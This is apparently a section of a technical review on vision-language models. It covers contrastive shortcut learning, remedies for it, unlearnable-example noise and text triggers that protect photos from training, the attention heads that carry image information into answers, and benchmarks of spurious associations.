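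They also trained seven encoders with different settings on pictures of objects overlaid with copies of a handwritten digit. Encoders with a lower loss recognised the digits better and the objects worse. In another set of pictures, where objects varied in colour, shape and texture, a lower temperature improved the probes' accuracy on shape and texture but reduced it on colour. Making the task harder changed which features the model learned but did not make it learn all of them.

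This explanation fits Bleeker and colleagues' results better than the theorem does. It explains why VSE++ failed completely, why the effect grew gradually as the range of possible numbers increased, and why numbers did no harm when they appeared in only the image or only the caption. It does not settle how often ordinary captions have the same effect. The loss in a large batch of web data rarely gets close to zero, and few natural features identify a pair as reliably as a serial number.

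### Two partial remedies

Training a model to reconstruct its input is one way to make it keep more of the content. Chen and colleagues found that their random bits did far less harm to a variational autoencoder, which is trained for reconstruction, than to contrastive models.

Bleeker and colleagues tested *latent target decoding*, a version of this idea that Bleeker had developed with Yates and de Rijke in *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval* (2022). It adds a small network that uses the caption encoder's embedding to predict the embedding that a separate, general-purpose sentence encoder gives the same caption. If the caption encoder records only a number, the prediction will be poor.

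The obvious alternatives have drawbacks. A network that reconstructs the caption word by word may learn to guess likely words and mostly ignore the embedding. Reconstructing the photograph would require the embedding to record a lot of local detail that no caption mentions. Predicting a sentence embedding avoids both problems. It directly affects only the caption encoder, but the image encoder presumably benefits too, because it must match caption embeddings that now contain more of the content.

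The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ can simply be added to the contrastive loss, or it can act as a constraint:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}+\lambda\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}}{\eta}-1\right)$$

During training, the weight $\lambda$ rises while the reconstruction loss is above the limit $\eta$ and falls when it is below. This keeps the model from improving the reconstruction in ways that worsen matching. In the earlier work, only the constraint reduced the problem. In the 2024 experiments, the constraint worked best for VSE++, but simply adding the reconstruction loss worked best for CLIP.

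The second remedy, *implicit feature modification*, comes from Robinson and colleagues. It makes the matching task harder by moving the embeddings against whatever features currently separate true matches from false ones. This sounds complicated but amounts to lowering the similarity of the true match by a small amount $\epsilon$ and raising that of each false match by the same amount:

$$p=\frac{e^{(s^+-\epsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\epsilon)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{(s_k^-+\epsilon)/\tau}}$$

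In the earlier two-pair example with printed numbers, similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 at a temperature of 0.1 left a gradient of only 0.18. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the similarities become 0.5 and 0.3, and the gradient rises to about 1.2. Training uses the average of the original and modified losses, leaving a gradient of about 0.7 to strengthen other features. In Robinson and colleagues' own tests on images, this method improved recognition of colour, shape and texture together.

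Bleeker and colleagues trained both models on data with unique numbers, added one remedy at a time, and tested without numbers. In the table, the percentages are the share of the lost score that each remedy recovered, compared with models from the same set of runs:

| Model and data | Latent target decoding | Implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 463.6 (26%) | 495.2 (55%) |
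| CLIP, COCO | 223.4 (25%) | 235.5 (26%) |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 274.6 (67%) | 3.2 (0%) |
| VSE++, COCO | 71.3 (19%) | 0.7 (0%) |

In most cases, neither remedy came close to full recovery. Latent target decoding helped both models, while implicit feature modification did not help VSE++. A likely reason is that the modified loss only requires a larger gap between true and false matches, and a model can widen that gap by relying even more on the numbers. CLIP already represented the content of photographs, so the stronger gradient could help preserve it. VSE++, which was trained from scratch, would have had to learn that content when the numbers were easier to learn. Numbers alone can't satisfy the reconstruction loss, which may be why latent target decoding helped VSE++ too.

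On data without planted numbers, latent target decoding raised VSE++ by 11 points on Flickr30k and 7 on COCO and left CLIP unchanged. Implicit feature modification lowered VSE++ by 9 and 4 points, respectively, and raised CLIP by 1 to 3. A method can therefore undo a good part of the damage from a planted number and still do very little for ordinary training.

### Noise that leaves little to learn

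Data owners can use the same effect on purpose, to make their pictures useless for training. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced the method for image classifiers. Normal training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to lower its loss on each picture $x$ with label $y$. Huang and colleagues also adjust the picture, by adding noise $\delta$ too faint for people to see, to lower the same loss:

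$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_\delta\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right]$$

This is called a *min-min* problem because both steps minimise the loss. Error-minimising noise brings the loss on a picture close to zero, which leaves little gradient for learning the picture's content. The better-known adversarial noise instead raises the loss to make a trained model fail.

The noise can be the same for all pictures in a class or different for each picture. Noise shared by a class is a direct shortcut because it predicts the label. Even random noise works this way if every class has its own pattern, though training for fewer passes avoids the effect. When each picture has its own noise, no obvious pattern is tied to the label, and random noise has no effect. Error-minimising noise still works, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the low loss it produces on each picture.

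They tested both forms on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A standard classifier trained on the original pictures recognised about 95 percent of new ones. When trained on pictures with individual noise, the same kind of classifier recognised 19.9 percent, and when the noise was shared within each class, it recognised 16.4 percent. Random guessing would give 10 percent.

Fu, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* that adversarial training can overcome this protection. This training alters each picture to raise its loss, so the model again has something to learn from. The paper proposes noise that keeps the loss low even after such alterations.

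### Noise and captions

In *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to captioned pictures, such as personal photographs posted with a name. They first tried adding noise to the pictures alone, which gave less protection than in classification, particularly on small datasets. They attribute this to how widely captions vary.

In classification, thousands of pictures share the label "cat", so their noise can converge on similar patterns, which a model soon learns to link to the label. With captions, the noise has to move each picture towards its own text. One photograph may need to match "a girl in a pink shirt has jumped into the air" and the next a caption about dogs in the snow. These captions have very different embeddings, so noise that lowers the loss for one pair teaches the model little that it can use on another.

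Bleeker and colleagues' numbers worked so well, even though they differed from one photograph to the next, because the digits on each photograph always matched those in its caption. A model that had learned to read and compare digits could use this skill on every pair. Noise on the pictures alone provides no single rule for every pair when the captions have little in common.

Liu and colleagues therefore changed the captions too. Their method, *multi-step error minimisation*, puts a short *text trigger* in front of each caption and chooses both the trigger and the noise to lower the contrastive loss:

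$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\left[\min_{\delta,\,t}\;\mathcal{L}\big(x+\delta,\;t\oplus c\big)\right]$$

Here $t\oplus c$ is caption $c$ with trigger $t$ in front. The noise can now match the trigger, which the method chooses to be easy to match, instead of whatever the caption describes. This gives the model a link between two planted features, as the numbers did. Altering only one side is also a problem in generative models, where Zhao and colleagues note that the other side remains a learnable signal.

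Liu and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on Flickr30k, COCO and Flickr8k, a set of 8,000 photographs, and tested them on unaltered pairs. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which a correct caption was among the first ten, with the median rank of the correct caption in brackets:

| Training data | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 22.7% (58) | 46.5% (12) | 65.1% (5) |
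| Image noise only | 13.8% (117) | 9.6% (197) | 1.7% (1,213) |
| Noise and short trigger | 4.1% (304) | 3.8% (412) | 1.7% (1,705) |
| Noise and longer trigger | 3.8% (308) | 3.9% (445) | 0.8% (1,883) |
| Random ranking | 1.2% (727) | 1.0% (711) | 0.2% (3,419) |

The trigger helped most on the small datasets. On COCO, image noise alone ruined retrieval, and adding the short trigger changed only the median rank. Liu and colleagues expected the noise to work better on a larger collection, because more of its captions resemble each other. So the claim that image noise is weak applies mainly to small, varied collections. The researchers also tried noise that *raises* the loss, but it had almost no effect on COCO, where 63.8 percent of pictures still had a correct caption in the first ten.

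The protected models still performed better than chance. Liu and colleagues describe their results as nearly half of random guessing, referring to the median rank. On Flickr30k, the models ranked a correct caption in the top ten almost four times as often as random ranking would, so they had learned a little of the content.

Several other observations also suggest that models learned to match noise with triggers. After the first pass through the data, training loss was lower with triggers than with image noise alone, and retrieval on clean data stopped improving sooner. In one example, a picture of a glass, models trained on clean data or image noise relied mostly on the word "glass", while the model trained with triggers relied on the first three words of the caption, where the trigger would have been. A map of the embeddings showed that different captions of one photograph lie close together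 in a normal model but were scattered in the protected model, where each lay close only to the copy of the photograph it had been paired with.

Many of the triggers are meaningless strings of words, so a person collecting the data could easily spot and delete them. Liu and colleagues also generated more natural triggers, such as "Next, suddenly", but these gave weaker protection. On COCO, the median rank of the correct caption was 1,356 with the natural triggers and 1,705 with the original ones.

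### Transfer to other models

A data owner can't know which model someone will train, so the protection has to work on models other than the one used to make it. Liu and colleagues made their noise and triggers with a convolutional encoder, ResNet-50, then trained CLIP models with two other encoders on the protected data. On Flickr30k, the median rank of the correct caption went from 10 to 404 for a larger convolutional encoder and from 9 to 343 for a transformer, compared with 12 to 445 for ResNet-50 itself. The shortcut transferred well between models trained from scratch.

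It transferred less well to a model that had already been trained. Liu and colleagues took OpenAI's released CLIP models and trained them further on photographs of celebrities with invented names, to see whether they would learn which name belonged to which face:

| Image encoder | Before further training | Unprotected photographs | Noise and short trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.6% | 80.7% | 6.7% |
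| ResNet-101 | 3.3% | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| Transformer (ViT-B/32) | 3.0% | 94.0% | 93.3% |

The figures are again the percentage of cases with a correct match in the first ten. Protection worked for both convolutional models and failed almost completely for the transformer. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and starting parameters explain this. Neither difference seems enough on its own, since the noise did affect a transformer trained from scratch and a pretrained convolutional model that hadn't been used to make the noise. A pretrained transformer may already represent faces well enough to learn the names before it learns to detect noise designed for another kind of encoder.

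This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to protect photographs, because people adapt released models more often than they train new ones from scratch, and most current image encoders are transformers. It also affects how far we can generalise from Bleeker and colleagues' results, since the only pretrained model they tested was the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Legible digits aren't tailored to one kind of encoder, so they might well displace the content in a pretrained transformer too, but Bleeker and colleagues didn't test that.

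## 2023 to 2026: How text-generating models use the image

A generative vision-language model can often lower its training loss without using the image, because it can predict much of the answer from the question. This can happen even if nobody has tampered with the training data. How much the model relies on the image depends on how much loss remains after it uses the text, and on how well the network carries information from the image tokens to the answer.

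### One question, step by step

Suppose someone shows the picture of the red cube and the blue sphere to LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA, and asks "What colour is the cube?" According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), the model uses CLIP's image encoder at a resolution of 336 pixels. With 14-pixel patches, that gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. Each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers, which the projector converts into 5,120 numbers to match the length of the language model's word embeddings, as *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The projector has two layers, whereas the first LLaVA's was a single matrix.

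The language model receives the image tokens and the question as one sequence. In every layer, a token can take in information only from earlier tokens. If the image comes first, a word in the question, such as "cube", can use information from the image tokens, but the model processes the image tokens the same way whatever the question is. Liu and colleagues chose the order at random when they trained the first LLaVA, so the image tokens could use information from the question when it came first.

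After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If "red" is the most likely, the model adds "red" to the sequence and repeats the process until it produces an end token.

Training uses the same probabilities. For a picture $v$, a question $q$ and a correct answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the *autoregressive loss* is

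$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid v,q,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the correct answer tokens before $y_t$. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.7 and the end mark 0.95, the loss is 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41. The question tokens add nothing to the loss.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they updated only the projector, using 595,000 pictures from Conceptual Captions. Each picture came with a request for a brief description, and its original caption served as the answer. In the second, they updated the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written these from captions and the coordinates of labelled objects, without access to the pictures. Wherever GPT-4 filled a gap with a plausible guess, the loss would reward LLaVA for making the same guess.

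Newer models keep this design but change its components. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), LLaVA-NeXT achieves a higher resolution by encoding smaller sections of the picture as well as the whole. Qwen's models merge four neighbouring patches into one token. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports that a token covers 28 × 28 pixels in Qwen2-VL and 56 × 56 in Gemma 3. A star 28 pixels wide could fill a whole token in Qwen2-VL but only a quarter of one in Gemma 3.

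### What the text predicts and what the image adds

*Residual Decoding* (2026) defines the language prior as the probability of an answer given only the text, and compares it with the probability given both text and image. The logarithm of the full probability splits into two terms:

$$\ln p(y\mid v,q)=\ln p(y\mid q)+\ln\frac{p(y\mid v,q)}{p(y\mid q)}$$

The term $\ln p(y\mid q)$ is the log-probability of $y$ given the text alone, and the other term is what the image adds. Increasing either term lowers the autoregressive loss.

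Suppose the training data often ask "What colour is the banana?", and the answer is "yellow" 90 percent of the time and "green" the rest. A model that considers ten colours equally likely has a loss of $\ln 10=2.30$. A model that ignores the picture but has learned how common each answer is has a loss of

$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.33$$

The text alone has removed 86 percent of the loss, so using the picture can reduce it by at most the remaining 0.33. If cars came in ten equally common colours, the text would not help answer "What colour is the car?", and using the picture could reduce the loss by the full 2.30, seven times as much.

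The gradients show why a model can get stuck at this point. On a picture of a yellow banana, the gradient on the score for "yellow" has size 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. On a picture of a green banana, it has size 0.9 in the opposite direction, but green bananas are nine times rarer. The two therefore cancel on average for anything that depends only on the question, but not for a visual feature that distinguishes yellow bananas from green ones, so the model still gets some signal to use the image.

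That feature could be something other than the banana's colour. If most green bananas in the data are shown on the plant, leaves would identify them nearly as well as colour does. A star added to every picture of a green banana, and to no others, would identify them perfectly.

The language model also learns its prior before it receives its first picture, from a great deal of text in which bananas are mostly yellow. The words it has already written also help it predict the next one. After "a red cube and a blue", grammar and common usage make the name of a shape likely, whatever the picture shows.

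Contrastive training does not reward guessing from text in this way. Its ideal score is the pointwise mutual information between picture and caption, which has the same form as the picture's term in the equation above. Dividing by how common a caption is removes the advantage of common captions.

Researchers estimate the two terms by asking a model the same question with and without the picture. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) measures the change in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If a picture raises the probability of "green" from 10 to 40 percent, the log-odds rise by 1.79, but the model still answers "yellow", so accuracy would not show the change. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) measures the prior by comparing the text-only probabilities of the model's own guess and the correct answer. For the green banana, this gives 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs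 by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) instead looks for the layer after which the picture begins to shape the answer, and finds that this layer's depth varies between models. All of these are estimates, because a model trained mostly on questions with pictures may behave oddly without one.

### Finding an object by its place

To answer the question about the cube, the model has to find the cube's colour, not the sphere's. The attention formula given earlier was simplified. Real models compute two vectors from each token, a *key* that they compare with the query and a *value* that goes into the average. Each such attention operation is called a *head*. The language model in Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 in all.

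Assouel and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B ties an object's features together through an internal code for its location, which they call a *position ID*. When the model had to complete a description of several objects, the vector at the last token mainly represented the next object's location around layers 19 and 20, and that object's colour and shape from about layer 23.

They tested this by changing the keys. The model received a picture of four objects in a two-by-two grid and had to name the colour of one of them. The researchers calculated the average difference between the keys at two locations, then added it to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other. This swapped the objects' location codes without changing their values. In the layers where the model retrieves features, the swap was 93 to 99 percent effective at making the model name the other object's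 colour. It was much less effective in earlier layers.

Weak position IDs also explain some of the errors. With nine objects that all differed in colour and shape, the model correctly described a missing object 99 percent of the time, but this fell to 89 percent when objects shared colours and shapes. Substituting the average position ID from the easier pictures raised it to 94 percent. With sixteen objects, accuracy fell from 79 to 59 percent, and the substitution raised it to 70 percent. The substitution recovered about half of the loss in both cases, so either the remaining errors have another cause or the substitution doesn't fully correct the position IDs.

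Cui and colleagues studied where the location codes come from in five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families, using pictures of three objects in a line. Swapping the image tokens of the left and right squares reliably changed which colour the model named only when the swap included the strips of background around them. The image encoder had spread information about each object's location over background tokens. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) argues that such codes follow from the position signals that transformers attach to tokens.

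The language model can partly replace location information missing from the encoder. When Cui and colleagues removed that information, accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above the 33 percent expected from guessing, and the language model built its own location codes in its middle layers.

The researchers strengthened the encoder's location signal for ordinary photographs and asked the models how two objects were placed relative to each other. Accuracy rose from 53 to 72 percent for a small Gemma 3 model and from 60 to 82 percent for a small Qwen2-VL. This corrected 40 and 54 percent of the errors, compared with 10 and 13 percent for random changes. Tuning the strength for each picture overstates the result, but the gains persisted when the researchers chose the strength using separate pictures. In the cases that were corrected, the models had the location information but made too little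 use of it.

### The heads that carry the image into the text

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. Cutting off a single attention head from the image had little effect. In 80 percent of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5 percent of the correct answer's score. They therefore disabled a random three quarters of the heads, repeated this 10,000 times for each picture, and fitted a linear model to estimate how much each head contributes.

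The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, and similar heads were important for different pictures of the same kind of object. A head's attention to the image did not predict its importance. Attention was better at predicting how much individual image tokens contributed, with a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but many tokens with high attention contributed nothing, and some background tokens did contribute. An attention map is therefore weak evidence of which parts of a picture an answer depends on.

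A small group of attention heads can control what a model describes. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and looked for heads whose attention moved to whichever panel the question asked about. They then forced the top 100 to attend to one chosen panel while the model answered a question about the whole strip. The answer described the chosen panel 83.1 percent of the time, against 16.7 percent by chance. Redirecting 100 random heads failed, and redirecting all 1,152 produced gibberish. Some families of models with frozen encoders had no comparable group of heads, so not every generative model may work this way.

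Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced the whole route for a simpler question. Each picture was a strip of panels containing a shape and a letter, and the question might be "What is the letter inside the star?" The researchers ran the model on two different pictures with different questions and copied internal vectors from one run into the other. If a vector contains the answer itself, the second run should give the first run's letter. If it contains only a location, the second run should give whatever letter its own picture has there. Three groups of heads passed on a location:

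| Heads | Role | Layers | Answers that moved to the copied location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 binding heads | Match the word "star" to a panel | 15–21 | 85.9% |
| 16 relay heads | Carry the panel's location to the point where the answer begins | mostly 19–23 | 87.5% |
| 32 gaze heads | Retrieve what is at that location | 19–34 | 74.0% |

The same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The queries of the binding heads encoded the request for a star, and the keys of the image tokens encoded the layout of the picture. So in cross-modal binding here, a word in the question first selects a place in the image, and the features at that place then determine the answer.

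When Gandikota and colleagues hid the image from everything except the shape word and the gaze heads at the point of answering, the model still gave the right letter 95.1 percent of the time. When they hid the image only from the gaze heads, the model was right 88.2 percent of the time, because tokens in between had also picked up the letter. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6 percent. This redundancy helps reconcile the results with those of Kim and colleagues, because a few heads can be enough for a task even if the model can manage without any one of them.

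The gaze heads retrieve something more like a concept than a word. The researchers asked the model about coloured shapes in four languages, then copied the output of these heads from one run into another with a different picture and language. In 82 percent of cases, the model named the shape from the first run's picture in the second run's language. A separate group of 16 heads determined the language.

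Earlier answers also help the model keep its place. When the question had several correct letters, the model used the last one it had written to work out which panel came next. Blocking access to that letter made the model write it again 67.8 percent of the time. The text written so far can therefore guide how the model next uses the image, as well as being a source of guesses.

Most of these measurements come from artificial strips and one family of models, although Gandikota and colleagues found the same three groups of heads in versions with 2 to 32 billion parameters. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA and InternVL similarly relied on a few heads to identify an object in a photograph and a few largely different ones to locate it. However, disabling the identifying heads also made the models worse at locating objects.

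### Image tokens that resemble words in context

Training just a small projector can let a text-only language model use image tokens. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) offers part of the explanation. Older methods compared each image token with single words or word pieces from the model's vocabulary, while LatentLens compares it with the vectors the language model produces for words in real sentences. The researchers passed about 3 million captions through each language model, stored vectors from eight layers, and searched for the ones nearest to each image token. For a token showing a church tower, the nearest vector might be the one for "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

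GPT-5 judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the picture. Across 15 models, 68 percent of image tokens passed, compared with 32 and 24 percent for the two older methods. The standard was lenient, because a word also counted if it was only conceptually related or described something elsewhere in the picture. But it was the same for all three methods, and GPT-5 agreed substantially with human judges on 1,020 cases. Among released models, the share of tokens that passed ranged from 33 to 86 percent.

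Image tokens entering the language model were often closest to text vectors from its middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, rather than its first. Krojer and colleagues call this the *Mid-Layer Leap*. By the middle layers, a text token's vector reflects the meaning of the surrounding words, so the projector's output seems to resemble a word in context more than a word on its own.

With CLIP's encoder, image tokens showing a printed word were closest to the vector for that word, whereas with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, they were closest to generic words such as "screenshot". A word printed in a picture can thus reach the language model in nearly the same form as a word in the question, which would make it easy to use. But Krojer and colleagues did not test whether these resemblances affect the answers.

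### What carries over from a contrastive encoder

The language model in LLaVA-1.5 can use the question to select among 576 image tokens, so it can find the cube first and then retrieve the colour from the same place. CLIP only compares two vectors and has no such step, which is one reason to expect LLaVA-1.5 to make fewer attribute-object errors than CLIP. The errors with sixteen objects show that this step can still fail.

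However, the image tokens are a by-product of CLIP's training. The loss trains the patch tokens only through their effect on the summary vector. The patch vectors that come out of the last layer don't affect the summary, so they get no direct signal from the loss. Liu and colleagues experimented with patch features from both before and after that layer.

This choice may also affect which planted links reach a generative model. Since small patches act on CLIP largely through attention in its last layer, a model that takes its image tokens from an earlier point would avoid some of their effect. But a link that forms before that point would pass into the image tokens, and a language model trained on them could learn to use it.

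The encoder's training also affects how well the finished model describes pictures. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues built themselves, a judge gave captions an average of 6.8 out of 10 when the encoder was CLIP or SigLIP and 4.4 when it was DINOv2. They attribute the gap to DINOv2's lack of training on language. The encoders also differ in other ways, but the result is what we would expect if contrastive training makes visual features easier to express in words.

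### Training on images can remove a shortcut

Training on images can also improve binding, even in text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0 percent of questions correctly on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6 percent for the language model it was built from. To find out why, they trained a small transformer from scratch on a task about coloured shapes. The model might read a list containing "red circle" and "green triangle", then read that item A is the circle and item B is the triangle, and have to answer which item is red.

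The model answered perfectly on lists of up to eight shapes, but its accuracy averaged 37.2 percent on longer lists. It had learned to match positions in the list instead of connecting "red" to "circle". This shortcut, called *positional binding*, fails on lists longer than those in the training data.

The researchers then trained the same model on pictures of the shapes, using a frozen image encoder, and finally on a mixture of pictures and text. The training examples still never had more than eight shapes each. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 percent, averaged over 12 runs with three encoders. Copying internal vectors between examples showed that the model now relied mainly on the content of the words, a strategy the researchers call *symbolic binding*. Probes also showed that it had begun to store each colour with its shape.

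A picture adds many tokens to the sequence, so the model might have improved only because it was trained on more positions. Buzeta and colleagues tested this by inserting meaningless tokens into the text. Without any pictures, this raised accuracy on longer lists from 37.2 to 57.5 percent, so more varied positions explain a good part, but not all, of the gain. Pictures and meaningless tokens together gave 83.6 percent.

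They argue that the positional shortcut stops working because an object's place in a picture doesn't indicate which item belongs to it. This is consistent with the finding that generative models use position IDs, because those models first match the question to an object and then use its location to retrieve its other features. The text-only model used the object's place in the list instead of making that match.

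The evidence from released models is weaker. The ratio of symbolic to positional binding rose from 1.82 in Qwen3 to 2.46 in Qwen3-VL, but only from 1.38 to 1.50 in the Qwen2 pair and from 1.22 to 1.28 in the Qwen2.5 pair. The models in each pair may also differ in more than training on pictures. In the small model, the benefit probably depended on how the pictures were arranged. If every red shape had appeared in the same corner, location would have predicted the colour, and the model might have learned a new shortcut.

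## 2023 to 2026: Spurious associations learned from ordinary data

In ordinary photographs, boats are usually on water and pacifiers are usually in babies' mouths. A model can learn these surroundings along with the object, just as it can learn the sand in the camel pictures. Nobody planted these cues, so researchers first have to find out which ones a model has learned.

### Backgrounds in contrastive models

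Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, trace the problem to what captions leave out. A picture of a bird in a forest may have the caption "a photo of a landbird", which doesn't mention the forest. If most pictures with that caption have similar backgrounds, the model can learn to place a picture close to the word "landbird" based on the forest alone.

They tested five contrastive models on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations a model handles worst. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. All figures are for zero-shot classification:

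| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 41.0% | 81.6% | 75.2% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 80.4% | 27.5% | 78.3% | 68.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 88.6% | 27.6% | 80.5% | 74.0% |
| ALIGN | 72.3% | 50.0% | 82.4% | 78.2% |
| AltCLIP | 90.3% | 37.2% | 82.9% | 80.2% |

Four of the five models did worse on their worst group than random guessing between the two kinds of bird, which would be right half the time. The background is the likely reason, but worst-group accuracy alone can't prove it, because a model that answered "landbird" too readily for any picture would also do badly on water birds. Comparing the same birds on both backgrounds would separate the two explanations.

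The gaps on CelebA are much smaller, between 3 and 9 points. This fits an earlier finding in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) that contrastive models had not learned the link between hair colour and gender that researchers often study in ordinary classifiers. A likely reason is that those classifiers train on CelebA itself, where the correlation is strong, while CLIP trained on other pictures. We therefore can't infer what a model trained on the web has learned from a well-known bias in a dataset.

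To find cues that CLIP did learn, Yang, Nushi and colleagues ran an object detector over labelled pictures and compared CLIP's accuracy on pictures with and without each detected object $s$:

$$\delta(D,s)=\text{acc}(D\mid s\text{ present})-\text{acc}(D\mid s\text{ absent})$$

CLIP recognised pacifiers less accurately when there was no baby in the picture. But a large difference in accuracy doesn't always mean that the cue is spurious. A model may also miss taxis that aren't yellow, and in some cities yellow is arguably part of what people mean by a taxi. In this method, a person who knows the subject decides whether a cue is spurious.

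Printed words are probably the natural cue most similar to the digits that Bleeker and colleagues planted. If the caption of a book cover repeats the title, a model can match the caption to the image by reading the title and learn little about the illustration. Unlike the planted digits, the title describes the picture, so this link is a shortcut but not necessarily a spurious association.

### Testing objects with and without their usual surroundings

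Generative models could in principle avoid these mistakes, because they can use the question to look for the object. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. For each kind of object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. A detector then scored every picture for each suggestion. The researchers asked the model, in three wordings, whether the object was in each of the 50 or 100 highest-scoring pictures and the same number of lowest-scoring ones.

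They did this once with pictures that contained the object and once with pictures that didn't. The first set measures how much the model needs the cue to recognise the object, and the second measures how often the cue makes the model report an object that isn't there. For each object, they kept the cue with the largest effect. The table gives their averages on COCO:

| Model | Object recognised, with cue | Object recognised, without cue | False "yes", with cue | False "yes", without cue |
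|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Keeping the largest of many effects exaggerates the average, but Hosseini and colleagues also compared their gaps with a random baseline and found them statistically significant. Missing context may not be the only cause of the recognition gap. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to recognise because it is smaller, darker or partly hidden, as well as because there is no road. This objection applies less to the false reports, where the object is absent, but those depend on correct labels. The researchers therefore excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls, which COCO often leaves unlabelled.

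Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, had smaller gaps than Qwen2-VL-7B on COCO but larger gaps on a subset of ImageNet. There, its recognition fell by 13.8 points without the cue, compared with 6.7 for the older model. These results don't show a clear improvement between generations, and Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank models. All the models they tested are small by the standards of late 2026, so the gaps may differ in size for the strongest current systems.

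They removed the object from real photographs by deleting the image patches that covered it, leaving the rest intact. Three models still reported the object in 35 to 40 percent of COCO pictures with the cue and about 15 or 16 percent of those without it. The missing patches leave a gap in the shape of the object, which might itself be a clue, but both sets of pictures have this gap, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference in rates.

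Some of the bias seems to come from the image encoder. Hosseini and colleagues trained a simple classifier on averaged patch embeddings, with no language model involved, and found a recognition gap of about 6 points, close to that of Qwen2-VL on the same dataset. The classifier could also have learned the cue from its own training images. The gap changed with the choice of those images but remained substantial for nearly all classes.

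### Starting from a model's mistakes

SpurLens can only test cues that GPT-4 proposes and a detector can find. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's errors instead. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures wrong. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out the errors that a misleading cue might explain. This left 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.

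They then tested each suspected cue with artificial pictures. If the model had answered "rainy" for a sunny scene because someone held an umbrella, for example, they used an image generator to make ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without. The researchers kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 percentage points. The 124 cases that passed make up the SpuriVerse benchmark.

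Each version had only ten pictures, so some of the 124 cues may have little real effect. If a cue had no effect and a model was right half the time with or without it, accuracy would still drop by 30 points or more about 13 percent of the time by chance, and each case had three chances to pass, one per model. Other cues are not spurious associations in the strict sense. A model can mistake a mannequin for a person because they look alike, even if the two never appeared together in training. About a third of the cases do involve things that usually occur together, such as ski poles and skiing.

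On the 124 original questions, the 15 models tested scored between 17 and 35 percent, while random guessing would score 41 percent. The scores were low partly because every question was one that GPT-4o had already got wrong, and GPT-4o had the lowest score. On the artificial pictures with the cue, the models scored between 24 and 50 percent, compared with 68 to 85 percent on ordinary questions from the same sources.

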